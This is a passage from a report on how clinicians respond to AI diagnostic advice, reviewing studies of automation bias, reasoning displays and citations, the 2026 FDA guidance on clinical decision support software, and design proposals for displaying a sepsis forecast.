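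Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors recognise the model's errors. The results support this only when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses. Doctors who saw the reasoning followed wrong advice about as often as those who saw a single diagnosis with little explanation. They did better than that group partly because they followed correct advice more often, and partly because GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning, compared with 75% when it did not.

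The radiologists also don't seem to have relied much on the steps when judging a diagnosis. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, they accepted it 94.0% of the time with a faulty explanation and 90.8% with a correct one. Only four of the 20 cases had a wrong diagnosis in the step-by-step format, so the figure for wrong advice could change considerably with other cases.

Training doctors to use AI does not fully protect them from its mistakes either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a randomized trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six invented cases and could consult GPT-4o. One group received suggestions without errors, and the other received suggestions with serious mistakes that the researchers had inserted. About 70% of the participants consulted the model, and those exposed to the mistakes scored significantly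 lower on diagnostic reasoning.

Experience reduces the influence of wrong suggestions but does not remove it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

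#### A more encouraging result from intensive care

*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a patient chart and a nurse played by a researcher. The physicians chose drug and fluid doses for patients with sepsis, then saw a recommendation that they believed came from an AI system. They said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They said they would either stop or seek a senior opinion on 92% of the unsafe recommendations.

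The explanations probably did little to help physicians recognise unsafe advice. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) analysed the 19 physicians with usable eye-tracking data and found that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe. Nearly all the extra attention went to the recommendation itself. Looks at each explanation rose only from 75 to 94 on average, which could be due to chance in such a small sample. Festor and colleagues also found no increase in attention to the chart or monitor. The physicians may simply have recognised the doses as dangerous because the researchers had made them extreme, whereas a forecast of 150 ml of urine is much less obviously wrong.

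The physicians' usefulness ratings did not match how much they looked at the explanations. A hospital therefore can't use doctors' opinions of a sepsis chain to find out whether it helps.

#### Citations and routine care

Showing doctors the sources for an AI answer can both help and mislead them. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI answer with citations, judged whether the citations supported it, and could revise their answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The AI answers led physicians to correct 110 wrong answers but also to abandon 23 correct ones.

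When the AI was wrong and the physician had been right, the physician kept the correct answer in 23 of 25 cases where no citation seemed to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 where one did. These numbers are small, and doctors already persuaded by the AI's answer may have judged its citations more generously. But the difference is large enough to matter for any display with links to sources.

One trial in routine care found no sign that doctors copied a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* trained a classifier to tell the clinical notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who did not. The classifier did little better than chance, which is evidence against widespread copying, but this method could easily miss a few doctors who accepted a wrong assessment.

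Doctors may find advice like the sepsis forecast the hardest to resist. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to a system more as its output becomes harder to check, and that explanations do not consistently reduce this tendency, known as automation bias. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly concludes that nearly every type of explanation affects how much weight clinicians give to AI advice, without necessarily helping them tell good advice from bad.

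### What the FDA expects

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that counts as a medical device. A 2016 law exempts some software that supports doctors' decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains how the agency interprets the four conditions for this exemption. Software has to meet all of them:

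| Condition | How the Heidelberg model would probably fare |
|---|---|
| It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns of repeated measurements | Doubtful, because its input includes repeated blood pressure readings |
| It displays or analyses medical information, such as single test results | Laboratory results qualify, but the repeated readings may not |
| It supports a professional's judgement without giving a specific diagnosis or directive | Fails, because it predicts that a particular patient will develop sepsis |
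| A professional can independently review the basis of its recommendations | Fails if the decision is time-critical, and the forecast has no stated basis |

The guidance's examples of devices include software that detects sepsis from a patient's medical information and raises an alarm, and software that uses hourly heart rate and oxygen readings to warn of deterioration. The FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for some tools that predict future cardiovascular events, but it does intend to enforce them for a tool that predicts an event within the next 24 hours. A company that sold the Heidelberg model as a sepsis warning would therefore almost certainly be selling a device, however clearly the model wrote its steps. It could still sell the model, subject to FDA oversight.

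Displaying the chain doesn't give a clinician time to read it. The FDA holds that doctors making urgent decisions are unlikely to have time to review the basis of a recommendation. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency moved this limit from the third condition to the fourth but did not define "time-critical". A developer could argue that a day's warning leaves enough time, though the example of the 24-hour cardiovascular prediction makes that harder to argue.

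The FDA's advice on independent review is still a useful checklist for a display. It recommends that software identify its inputs, describe its method and test results in plain language, and show how its logic applies to the patient. A sepsis chain shows clearly how the scoring rules apply, because it lists each organ's measurements and points. The FDA also recommends making missing or unexpected inputs visible, but the Heidelberg chain can present a default value as if it had been measured.

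The chain's largest gap is that it contains no reason for the forecast that a doctor could review. In one of the FDA's examples, a tool that suggests follow-up after a mammogram counts as a device partly because doctors can't see which variables influenced its suggestions. There would be a stronger case for exempting a chain that scored only the first day, since it would contain no forecast and no prediction of sepsis, though the repeated blood pressure readings might still disqualify it.

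### Choosing what to display

A clearer display would treat measurements, calculations and forecasts differently:

| Present wording | Clearer display |
|---|---|
| "the minimum Platelet count is 310.0" | 310, linked to the laboratory result and its time |
| "The maximum Bilirubin (Total) is 1", if nobody ran the test | Not measured; 0 points assumed |
| "the renal SOFA will be 4" | 4 points if urine output is below 200 ml (calculated by code) |
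| "Urine output will be 150.0" | Forecast: 150 ml, with a range and the past error rate |
| "The patient will develop sepsis" | Meets the sepsis rule if the forecast is correct |

A link on a number should open the exact reading in the patient's record or, for a total, the list of entries and their sum. Chanda and colleagues' results are a reason to attach each link only to the number it supports. A real platelet count is not evidence about tomorrow's urine output, but a screen full of working links could make the whole prediction look well supported.

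Code should recompute every subscore, total and difference, and withhold the verdict if any of them differs from the chain, unless code already calculates the scores, as in a hybrid design. The display should not use the same green tick for calculations and forecasts, because a correct calculation can start from a wrong forecast.

Forecasts should appear separately on the screen, ideally at the top, because the alarm depends on them. The display should also show how often similar alarms have been correct. It could add what would change the verdict: the man does not meet the sepsis rule if he passes at least 500 ml of urine and his other forecasts are correct. Nurses could watch for that amount during the day, and the software could withdraw the alarm as soon as he reached it.

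The best time to show the forecast is less certain. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) divides remedies for overreliance into those that make people weigh the evidence themselves and those that explain the system or its reliability. The software could encourage doctors to weigh the evidence by asking them to estimate the next day's urine output before it shows its forecast. But Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped more when doctors saw them before forming their own hypotheses.

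A hospital could compare both versions in a randomized trial with planted errors. Some chains would contain a wrong platelet count, others a wrong subscore, and others a forecast that did not come true. The researchers should count both how many errors doctors catch and how many correct alarms they reject, because if a display made doctors distrust every alarm, they would reject all the false ones along with the correct ones.
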